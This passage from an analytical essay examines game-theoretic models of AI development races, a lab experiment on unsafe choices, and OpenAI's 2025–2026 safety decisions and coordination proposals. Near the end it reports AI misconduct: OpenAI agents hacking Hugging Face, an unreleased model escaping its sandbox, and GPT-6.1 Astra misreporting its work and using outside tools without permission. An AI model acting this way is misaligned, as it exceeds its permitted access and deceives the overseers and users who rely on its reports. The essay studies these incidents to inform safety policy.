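Real open releases are partial. A company that publishes a discovery six months late has a six-month head start. It can also keep its most useful research private, and it has a strong incentive to do so if everyone else is publishing. Releasing a finished model for anyone to download lets other people run it, but need not reveal how to build the next one. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals and people who want to misuse AI, and Gan's model includes neither group. Gan's result shows how much of the pressure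 to hurry comes from the ability to keep a lead, but for these reasons I don't think it is an argument for today's open models.

### When only one company slows down

If one of the three racing companies cuts its research to 0.06%, the level under the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction they would achieve if all three cut to that level. If one company cuts its research only to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, whereas a rule holding all three to 10% would lower it to 52%.

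Most of this benefit comes from the careful company's own AI becoming safer. If the rivals didn't respond, the risk would still fall to about 61%, so their restraint lowers it by only about four more percentage points. The two rivals still compete with each other for the prize, and each still ignores the harm its speed does to others.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. According to UChicago Harris, a company that can credibly commit to being slower and safer should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Gan's model shows why this might not happen. When one company holds back, the others are more likely to win. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down, but speeding up may also improve their odds of winning by more than it would have before. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the prize and the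 number of companies.

When one company holds back slightly, its rivals slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times *B*, where *N* is the number of companies, and speed up if it is less. With two companies, the rival always slows down. With three, the threshold is 3*B*, which is the prize Gan assumes, so a small cut produces no initial response. With four, the threshold is 8*B*, so rivals facing a prize of 3*B* would want to speed up, but they can't because they already spend 95% on research, the maximum in Gan's calibration.

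Even if all the companies promised to slow down, the problem would remain without enforcement. Once they had all slowed to the agreed speed, each would gain by secretly speeding up, because its rivals' restraint would make it easier to take the lead. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

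## When self-interested rivals slow down without an agreement

Real developers, unlike the companies in Gan's model, can watch one another and adjust their speed. Since a disaster would end every developer's future profits, fear of one might restrain them even without a treaty or a regulator. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, works out when this would happen.

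### A safety threshold that keeps rising

Two firms develop AI. At every moment, each chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability *A* is the total progress it has made. A safety threshold *X* represents how much capability people can handle safely, given the state of safety research and institutions. It rises at a steady speed *g*, which is slower than racing.

The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold. If *D* is that distance, the hazard is

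λ(*D*) = 0 if *D* ≤ 0, and λ(*D*) = λ₀ + φ(*D*) if *D* > 0.

The hazard is zero until a firm crosses the threshold. It then becomes λ₀ (which may be zero), and φ(*D*) can add to it as the leader gets further ahead. AI above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up, even if both firms pause, so this is a state risk.

Until a disaster happens, firm 1 earns profit at the rate e^(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂). Its own progress raises its profit, and its rival's progress lowers it. Because α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. Firm 1 therefore tries to maximize

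*V*₁ = ∫ e^(−*rt*) × (chance of no disaster by time *t*) × e^(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂) d*t*,

where *r* is the rate at which it discounts future profits. The firms care about nothing else. They would slow down more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

### Three levels of hazard

In this model, pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold, which keeps the hazard at zero. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two firms are both at the threshold and that racing is twice as fast as pacing. A firm that races instead of pacing adds 20 percentage points a year to its own profit growth and takes 15 points from its rival's. The hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

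If both firms pace, each gives up 20 points of growth but gets back 15 because its rival has slowed down too. Restraint therefore costs each firm only 5 points. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up the full 20. Each firm compares these costs with the hazard it would avoid:

| Hazard per year | Both slow down (cost: 5 points) | Only the leader slows down (cost: 20 points) | Stable behavior |
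|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Not worth it | Not worth it | Racing |
| 10% | Worth it | Not worth it | Racing or pacing |
| 25% | Worth it | Worth it | Pacing |

The cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

Below the lower cutoff, a firm that races from a tie is sure to get at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does. That is more than it would get if both paced, so lasting restraint isn't stable. Above the upper cutoff, racing isn't stable, because a leader gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never slows down, since the danger disappears until the rival catches up. This works only for a firm that is ahead. If the firms are level, slowing down alone doesn't make anyone safer, because the rival keeps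 pushing the frontier forward.

A low hazard in this sense can still be very dangerous. At 3% a year, two racing firms face a 45% chance of disaster within 20 years, and they race anyway because the extra growth is worth more to them than the added safety of slowing down. The cutoffs rise with the profits at stake. If racing added 100 percentage points a year to a firm's profit growth, a leader would slow down alone only if the hazard exceeded 100% a year, a rate equivalent to a 63% chance of disaster within twelve months.

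Faster safety progress favors pacing, because firms then gain less growth by racing. If the threshold rose at 90% of racing speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 5% and 20% to 1% and 4%. Patience can also favor pacing, because patient firms give more weight to the higher hazards they would face later in a race. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the firms' distance from the threshold, racing can stay stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. This is because racing firms then move away from the threshold so slowly that they face little danger for a long time.

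Even a high hazard may not restrain firms that are already far above the threshold. They would have to pause for a long time, losing growth while the danger continued, so the leader may prefer to race forever. Fear of disaster therefore restrains firms best before they have gone far past the threshold. This is a serious limitation in practice, because nobody can measure where the threshold is. In the model, both firms know it exactly, and it rises at the same speed however much they spend on safety.

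### Why expectations matter at intermediate hazards

When racing and pacing are both stable, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which one firm is slightly ahead and exactly at the threshold. Racing is worth 0.3448 per unit of the firm's current profit. Pacing until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 if the rival then keeps racing, but 0.3699 if the rival then starts pacing too.

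With these payoffs, the leader should slow down if it sees at least a 17% chance that its rival will reciprocate. This threshold is low because the leader's lead is small, so it soon finds out what the rival will do. If its lead were three times as large, it would do better to race even if it were certain that the rival would reciprocate. In the basic race model, by contrast, a large lead lets the leader be more careful and still win. Here, the leader has to give up a lead that earns it money in order to slow down.

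Two firms can sustain pacing without a contract if each paces as long as both always have, and races forever once either one stops. This threat is credible at intermediate hazards, because each firm's best response to a racing rival is to race. However, firms that cooperate for profit won't necessarily choose the safest course. Under some conditions, both can earn more by taking turns advancing beyond the threshold than by pacing.

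Leaders of AI companies have described similar preferences. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from the January 2026 World Economic Forum. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and answered, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Both men seem to want to slow down only if others do, as firms would when the hazard is intermediate. But such statements commit them to little, and an executive who intended to race might say the same thing.

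### When a shared disaster does not deter

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan argues that sharing a disaster removes its power to deter. Two rivals each decide when to deploy AGI. The one that deploys pays a cost *I* and gets a safe AGI worth *V* with probability π. Otherwise, there is a disaster that costs each rival *C*. If the loser gets no share of the prize, a developer's expected payoffs are:

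- π*V* − (1 − π)*C* − *I* if it deploys
- −(1 − π)*C* if its rival deploys

The disaster term is the same in both cases, so it cancels when the developer compares them. Deploying is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose *V* is 100, π is 40%, *I* is 10 and *C* is 200. A developer expects −90 if it deploys and −120 if its rival does, so it deploys at an expected loss. Doubling *C* lowers both payoffs by 120, so the developer is still better off by 30 if it deploys. Tan calls the range of prizes for which rivals deploy at a loss the "suicide region". For these values of π, *I* and *C*, the region runs from 25 to 325, and doubling *C* raises the upper limit to 625.

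Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that waits can expect to avoid the disaster. If waiting is worth 0 instead of −120, deploying is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 325, and a worse disaster raises that threshold.

But waiting would also be worth at least 0 in the AGI race if the rival waited too, so a developer that expected −90 from deploying would do better to hold back. The comparison with −120 is relevant only if the rival is about to deploy. Tan assumes roughly this, since the paper concerns a race already under way, in which rivals accelerate by default. The cancellation therefore shows why rivals race when they expect each other to deploy, but not that all rivals who share a disaster will expect this.

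Tan's discussion of monitoring supports this reading. If a leader could confirm that its rival could not deploy for a long time, it could take the disaster into account again and put safety first. Tan expects this restraint to break down near the end of the race, when a follower that sees the leader about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system.

The possible disaster also no longer cancels out of the comparison if a developer thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, but in this case fear of disaster makes the developer hurry. Suppose the developer in the example gives its own AI a 40% chance of being safe and its rival's 30%. Its expected loss if the rival deploys rises from 120 to 140, so the advantage of deploying first grows from 30 to 50. A worse disaster would increase that advantage further.

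Tan proposes two ways to make rivals wait. First, a regulator could penalize only the developer that deploys an unsafe AGI. The penalty would have to be 2*C* to make the developer as cautious as the rivals' combined interests require, and Tan concedes that no company or state could post that much collateral. Second, the rivals could share the prize. In the example, the loser's share would have to be 48% to have the same effect.

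### RAND's model of two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study a race between two countries for RAND, a US research organization. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by giving risk reduction a lower priority. If either accelerates, both bear a catastrophic cost *c*. With made-up values of 100 for arriving first and 20 for arriving second, and an 80% chance that a country wins if it alone accelerates, a country's expected payoffs are:

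| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | 60 | 36 − *c* |
| Accelerate | 84 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

If *c* is below 24, a country does better to accelerate whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the game between careful and careless developers described earlier. If *c* is above 24, a country does better to keep to the baseline when its rival does. It still does better to accelerate when its rival accelerates, because *c* is then part of its payoff from either choice and cancels, as in Tan's model.

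A country will not hold back alone at any value of *c*, because one country accelerating imposes the full cost on both. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if the danger were greater when both accelerate, because a country could then reduce the danger by holding back even if its rival did not.

This also explains much of the disagreement between Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most capable AI, so a leader can reduce it by slowing down, and its rival can see the slowdown and respond. In Tan's model, a developer that holds back changes only who deploys, and the danger stays the same. When two firms are level and one is sure to race, the other can't reduce the danger by itself in Fudenberg and Koh's model either. In both models, then, the prospect of a shared disaster won't restrain developers who can't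 reduce the danger alone and expect their rivals to race regardless.

The models also differ on whether a limited AI disaster would slow the race. Tan thinks it would do little, because it would mainly raise people's estimate of *C*, which cancels out. In the other two models, a higher estimate of the danger can make mutual restraint stable, though the rivals would still have to expect each other to slow down.

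That expectation is harder to sustain when AGI may be close. Abraham and colleagues also consider a version with many rounds, in which countries earn smaller returns until one of them develops AGI. Suppose *c* is 10 and each country must commit to one pace until then. If the chance of AGI is 10% per round, restraint is stable only if it earns a country at least 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the figure rises to 14. Earning more through restraint may be hard in practice, since faster development often brings better products sooner. When countries can respond to each other and AGI is remote enough, restraint can be stable as long as they earn more in the meantime by both holding back than by both accelerating.

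Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree on how great the danger is. If one put *c* at 10 and the other at 40, the less worried country would accelerate and the more worried one would do best to follow. Restraint therefore depends both on the danger itself and on whether rivals agree about it.

### What rivals can see

In the basic race model, teams often take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms find it harder to slow down when capabilities are hidden. These results are compatible because rivals in the two models learn different things and can respond in different ways.

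In the basic model, each team learns how capable its rivals are but not how careful they are being, and has no later chance to respond.

Fudenberg and Koh first assume that firms observe each other's progress over time, so each can tell whether the other is still pacing. They then represent secret internal models by assuming that a firm's progress becomes visible only after a fixed lag, when the firm deploys the model. A firm can cheat by racing during the lag and build a lasting lead before its rival responds. A longer lag produces a larger lead.

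At hazards between the two cutoffs, pacing is therefore stable only if the lag is short enough. Below the lower cutoff it fails with any lag, while above the upper one it can be sustained with any lag. In the example with cutoffs of 5% and 20% and a discount rate of 20% a year, firms facing a 10% hazard can sustain pacing with a lag of up to 2.4 years, but at a 6% hazard the limit is about five months.

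*Racing to Ruin* shows that faster news can also do harm. In its model, a firm that stops developing can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If the delay is usually long, both firms may race until a disaster happens, because neither can count on the other to respond in time. If each firm trusts the other to act rationally and news travels fast enough, both always stop eventually.

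Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival would never stop. In their example, each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the model's time units are years, both firms can still stop together when news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If the news takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race to disaster, because each would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. If the news arrives sooner, a firm can gain by stopping first, since a willing rival would soon follow.

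Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness about capabilities can reduce danger even when teams choose only once, if luck matters enough. As luck matters more, rivals who know they are equally capable quickly become more careful, while rivals who know only their own capability change their behavior more slowly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also argue that a technology race may depend less on luck as the path to success becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it greatly increased its spending. If AI follows a similar course, knowing exactly how close a rival is could become more dangerous as AGI approaches. The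 war also changed greatly between 1940 and 1942, so the bomb project is only weak evidence for this argument.

South Africa's nuclear program illustrates how secrecy can prevent a race. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues think its rivals didn't respond with programs of their own because they didn't know how far behind they were. But the same secrecy would also let a firm cheat on pacing.

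| Model | What rivals observe | Whether they can respond | Effect of openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic race model | Each other's capability | No | Often more dangerous |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Each other's capability, in a race partly decided by luck | No | Safer than private information unless a small lead is nearly decisive |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Each other's progress | Yes, by changing speed | Makes pacing easier |
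| *Racing to Ruin* | Whether the other has stopped | Yes, by stopping for good | Usually helps, but can prevent restraint when trust is limited |

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies let an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal progress, so that rivals learn of a breach before deployment. An evaluator might confirm that a company was keeping its progress in step with safety without revealing how close it was to AGI. Rivals would then have the information they need to pace their own development, but not the information that makes close competitors cut safety. The separation would be imperfect, because rivals could estimate a company's position by combining reports on its pace with what they learn from its released models.

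## Evidence on how people and companies behave under competition

The race models assume that developers work out their best move and make it. Real people may misjudge a risk, copy a rival without much thought, or refuse a gamble worth taking. Experiments can test directly whether people behave in these ways. Companies' decisions in 2025 and 2026 offer further evidence, but their causes are much harder to identify.

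### An AI race with paid volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play rival companies in a race for "technological supremacy". They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analyzed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

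In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each choice also earned a small payment, shown here for the player and then for the rival:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race was expected to last nine rounds. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Only a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of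 the rounds faced a 20% chance. Each player could see the rival's choices, progress and accumulated risk.

The next table gives the average earnings these rules imply for a nine-round race, and how often people actually chose Unsafe from the second round on:

| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who always chooses Safe | How often people chose Unsafe |
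|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

A single Unsafe choice was enough to beat a rival who always chose Safe, and it added little risk, so the temptation was strong in every group. If both players always chose Unsafe, they did far worse in the two riskier groups than if both always chose Safe. In the 10% group they did slightly better, so the high rate of Unsafe choices there is not a failure to cooperate.

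Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the rates were almost identical. They also expected people's willingness to take risks to predict their choices. Before the race, each person picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

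The researchers added the 10% group after seeing some of the results. Its members chose Unsafe about eight percentage points more often than the others. But they played later, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks.

### Matching a rival and falling behind

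The main findings come from an analysis the researchers had not planned. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's choice in the previous round. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe as if the rival had chosen Safe. For example, a player who chose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe choice would choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one.

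The size of this effect depends on the method. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds rise by a factor of 1.8 for a player who had just chosen Safe in a roughly level race. In a version that gives each pair its own baseline, the factor is 1.3 and falls just short of statistical significance. That version may understate copying, because copying itself raises or lowers a pair's baseline. But it helps account for players who are reckless by nature. Such a player may provoke a rival into choosing Unsafe and then choose Unsafe again, which looks like copying even if the rival's choice made no difference.

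The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern, as those ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

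One reason the results are muddled is that players get ahead by choosing Unsafe. A one-step lead means two more Unsafe choices than the rival, so the leaders include many of the least cautious people. The rules also gave players who were far behind a good reason, unrelated to fear, to choose Unsafe, because it always paid more in the round itself and a player who went on to lose could not suffer a setback.

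### What a small game can show about companies

Fernández Domingos and Han varied the danger in their experiment but held the competition constant, giving every player a rival. They had no group that developed the technology alone, so they could not measure how much competition reduces safety.

The stakes were also tiny, and the players were individuals with two minutes for each decision and no lawyers, regulators or reputation to consider. Unlike a careless player, who could hurt only himself, an AI company can hurt many other people. That might make its leaders more careful than the players if they care about harming others, or less careful if they count only the company's share of the damage.

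People's tendency to respond to what a rival does seems the finding most likely to carry over. Players of other repeated games often respond this way, and Fudenberg and Koh's account of restraint without an agreement depends on it. If people are more likely to choose Unsafe after a rival has done so, they are less likely to choose it after a rival has held back, so visible restraint might spread too.

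### A clause about careless rivals

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards they intend to apply to dangerous models. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported that this drew criticism. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

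There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will look for the capable model with the weakest safeguards. Once a rival has released a capable model with weak safeguards, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm. The argument is much weaker when the danger is losing control of the AI, because a second system that might escape its developer's control adds to the danger from the first.

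The clause also makes one company's precautions depend on another's, like the choices of the players who matched each other. If several companies adopted similar clauses, one careless release could lower standards at all of them, even if each stayed somewhat safer than the company it was reacting to.

OpenAI had worried about this kind of pressure years earlier in its charter, which Felstead quotes, describing a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". The charter's promise to assist a rival doesn't contradict the 2025 clause, because the promise applies to a careful rival and the clause to a careless one. But keeping the promise would take OpenAI out of the race, while using the clause would help it stay in.

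If OpenAI loosened a safeguard under this clause, competition would be part of the cause, since a rival would have to act first. The clause by itself is evidence that the company is prepared to loosen safeguards in that situation, but not that it has done so.

Law could limit the effect of such a clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it meets new requirements in California and the European Union. It described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI could lawfully loosen only those extra practices in response to a careless rival, so the clause would matter less if governments required more.

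The framework is likely to change again. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considers the original version, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for AI that can hack on its own. When it promised a revision in August 2026, OpenAI did not say whether the clause would stay.

### Telling competition apart from other causes

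Competition causes a safety lapse only if the company would have been more careful without rivals. Nobody can observe that directly, and a company may cut corners for reasons that have little to do with rivals. Its investors may want revenue soon, or its staff may believe that the system is safe or that a precaution is too expensive. If no law requires the precaution, any of these reasons may be enough for the company to skip it.

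In April 2025, for example, critics were accusing OpenAI of lowering its standards to release models faster and of publishing safety reports late. That is what a race would produce, but an impatient monopolist might do it too. Twelve former OpenAI employees had just told a court, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, that a planned corporate restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners. Their complaint was about whom the company would answer to, and pressure from investors doesn't require a rival. (They had worked at OpenAI, which makes them worth hearing, but they were also supporting one side of a lawsuit.)

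In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later explained that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. It had not monitored every training run or other use of its models in which a model had access to tools.

Competition could explain this gap, since monitoring takes computing power that a company could otherwise use to get ahead. But a company without rivals would also like to save computing power, so that motive alone could explain the gap. OpenAI could also have misjudged which work was dangerous.

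OpenAI's response to the incident suggests that error played a part. The company extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) that involved tools and models above a certain capability. It accepted this burden even though its rivals were as close as before. Its evidence about the danger had changed, as had the political pressure on it. So competition had not made the precaution impractical, though it may have left people less time to notice that they needed it.

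### When OpenAI accepted delay

OpenAI slowed down at least three times between June and September 2026, under varying outside pressure. The June delay is the weakest evidence of what a company will do by choice. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked for a staggered release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer because of security concerns. OpenAI might have slowed the release anyway, but the request makes it impossible to know.

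In August, OpenAI slowed its training and moved resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and put its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence from smaller ones. It also stopped many other internal uses of Astra until it could move them to more secure systems, moving safety research first.

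This is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes give up speed while its rivals keep going. Customers would hardly notice better security inside a research cluster, so OpenAI was not simply improving its product. But OpenAI had other reasons to act. TechSpot noted that the announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action in the Senate against companies that failed to slow down. A company whose agents have hacked another organization also has to worry about lawsuits and its reputation, whether or not it has competitors.

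The slowdown also did not delay GPT-6 Astra for long. OpenAI concluded on August 7 that the model might have critical hacking abilities, and released it within five weeks. These dates are consistent with the new safeguards being ready by then, but also with OpenAI releasing the model sooner than it would have without rivals.

OpenAI's leaders were thinking about rivals. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters of an urgency "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". That could be a reason to build better defenses or to hurry. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company later said its pause had hurt its competitive position and argued that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. Both points are plausible, but OpenAI made them while asking for rules that would also bind its rivals,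 so it had an interest in stressing how much restraint had set it back.

By September, a shortage of computing power may have made a longer slowdown more attractive to OpenAI. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that demand for Astra had left the company so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that can't serve all its customers gives up less by delaying a large training run, because it can profitably use the same chips to serve them. The shortage can't explain the August pause, because it followed Astra's release.

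Siddiqui also mentioned resignations and public warnings by former researchers, while Sam Altman was discussing a joint pause with rival companies. Competition may even have strengthened this pressure from staff, since worried researchers have more power over their employer when other companies are hiring.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release because of safety. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had become worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed on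 with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision that day and told the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI held back a more capable model because of what its own tests had found, even though it had a release date and rivals were close behind. That decision is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the race argument, in which a developer releases whatever it has as soon as it can.

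OpenAI may not have given up much by cancelling the model, though. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so it had new products to sell while it worked on the next one. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited only a month or two longer for an improved model. A developer whose best product was badly out of date would have faced a harder choice.

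Businesses won't trust an agent with important tasks if it claims to have done things it hasn't, and they can switch to a competitor. Competition could therefore have encouraged OpenAI to hold the model back, which fits Rinehart's argument that market pressure leads companies to correct bad behavior. A company without rivals would have had less to fear from disappointed customers, but also less reason to plan another release so soon after the last, so it isn't obvious whether it would have been more careful than OpenAI.

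OpenAI also had a public position to live up to. On the day the news broke, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Shelving a model makes that proposal more believable. The decision may still have been sincere, but a company that was not trying to persuade anyone might have decided differently.

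Holding back a release is also different from slowing research. OpenAI told Zeff that it would concentrate on making future models safer and that it expected them to be even more capable. In the race models, the speed at which a developer's capabilities advance matters most, and a company can keep advancing with models it never releases. The August pause is better evidence of restraint in research because it interrupted training.

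If developers published how many days they spent testing each model, outsiders could better judge how much competition matters. They could see whether testing gets shorter when a rival is about to release something, and whether a company that is slightly behind tests less than one with a comfortable lead. A company that tests for fewer days after a rival's launch may not be reacting to competitive pressure, though, because the launch may have shown that a new ability is less dangerous than people had feared.

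## What developers and governments agreed or proposed in 2026

When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, nothing required its rivals to do the same. Between July and December, employees, chief executives, outside researchers and the White House all proposed ways for developers to cooperate. The leading American companies have signed only one of these proposals, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which does not limit how fast they develop AI.

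### The employees' statement

In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about AI that automates AI research. According to the statement, the leading companies think they may be close to such automation, which could make capabilities advance faster than people can understand or control them. The signatories added that society might need a way to gain time, but that each company and country is under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

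The signatories ask only that the US government support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. As Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. The statement sets no speed limit or deadline and commits no company to anything. Someone who thought a slowdown in 2026 would be a mistake could still have signed it, because the ability to slow down is worth having even if nobody uses it.

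The signatories are more striking than the request. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public list of senior people at rival companies could give developers the trust they need to hold back if they are in a stag hunt, but it would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where they would race even if they trusted one another.

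Schulman also hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Amodei proposed some two months later.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for wanting a slowdown. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build its next generation. The second is the Hugging Face incident, which convinced him that more capable agents with similar flaws could do catastrophic damage.

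Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He doesn't want companies to stop training models. His proposal is close to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms advance only as fast as the safety threshold rises. But Amodei's evaluators would have to judge where the threshold is, which the firms in the model know exactly.

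Amodei's first step is for every frontier company to let a team of outside evaluators work inside it, with "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies, and he asked governments to require it of them.

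Evaluators who watch training could learn things that tests of finished models would miss, such as how close the company is to its next big advance. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Those supervisors have a regulator's legal powers, but an AI company could presumably ask its evaluators to leave unless a law prevented it.

This step alone doesn't slow anyone down, but Amodei considers it the key to verifying later commitments. Fudenberg and Koh suggested outside evaluators for the same purpose. For this to work, the evaluators would need permission to tell a company's rivals about a breach.

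The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The word "unchecked" suggests that a company could go faster if evaluators had confirmed its work was safe. Amodei acknowledges that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Felstead had raised the same problem in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated pause.

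The third step is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei describes three possible levels:

1. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. He considers this the most feasible.
2. They could agree to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.
3. They could set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves.

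The easiest of these agreements would do the least to slow the race. A government loses little by banning the use of AI for biological weapons, but it would have to develop AI somewhat more slowly to comply with the third level. Amodei argues that a government would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and still left each side able to deter the other. But missiles are much easier to count than software improvements, and AI, unlike a missile, can help its owner design a better version.

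### How company leaders and the president responded

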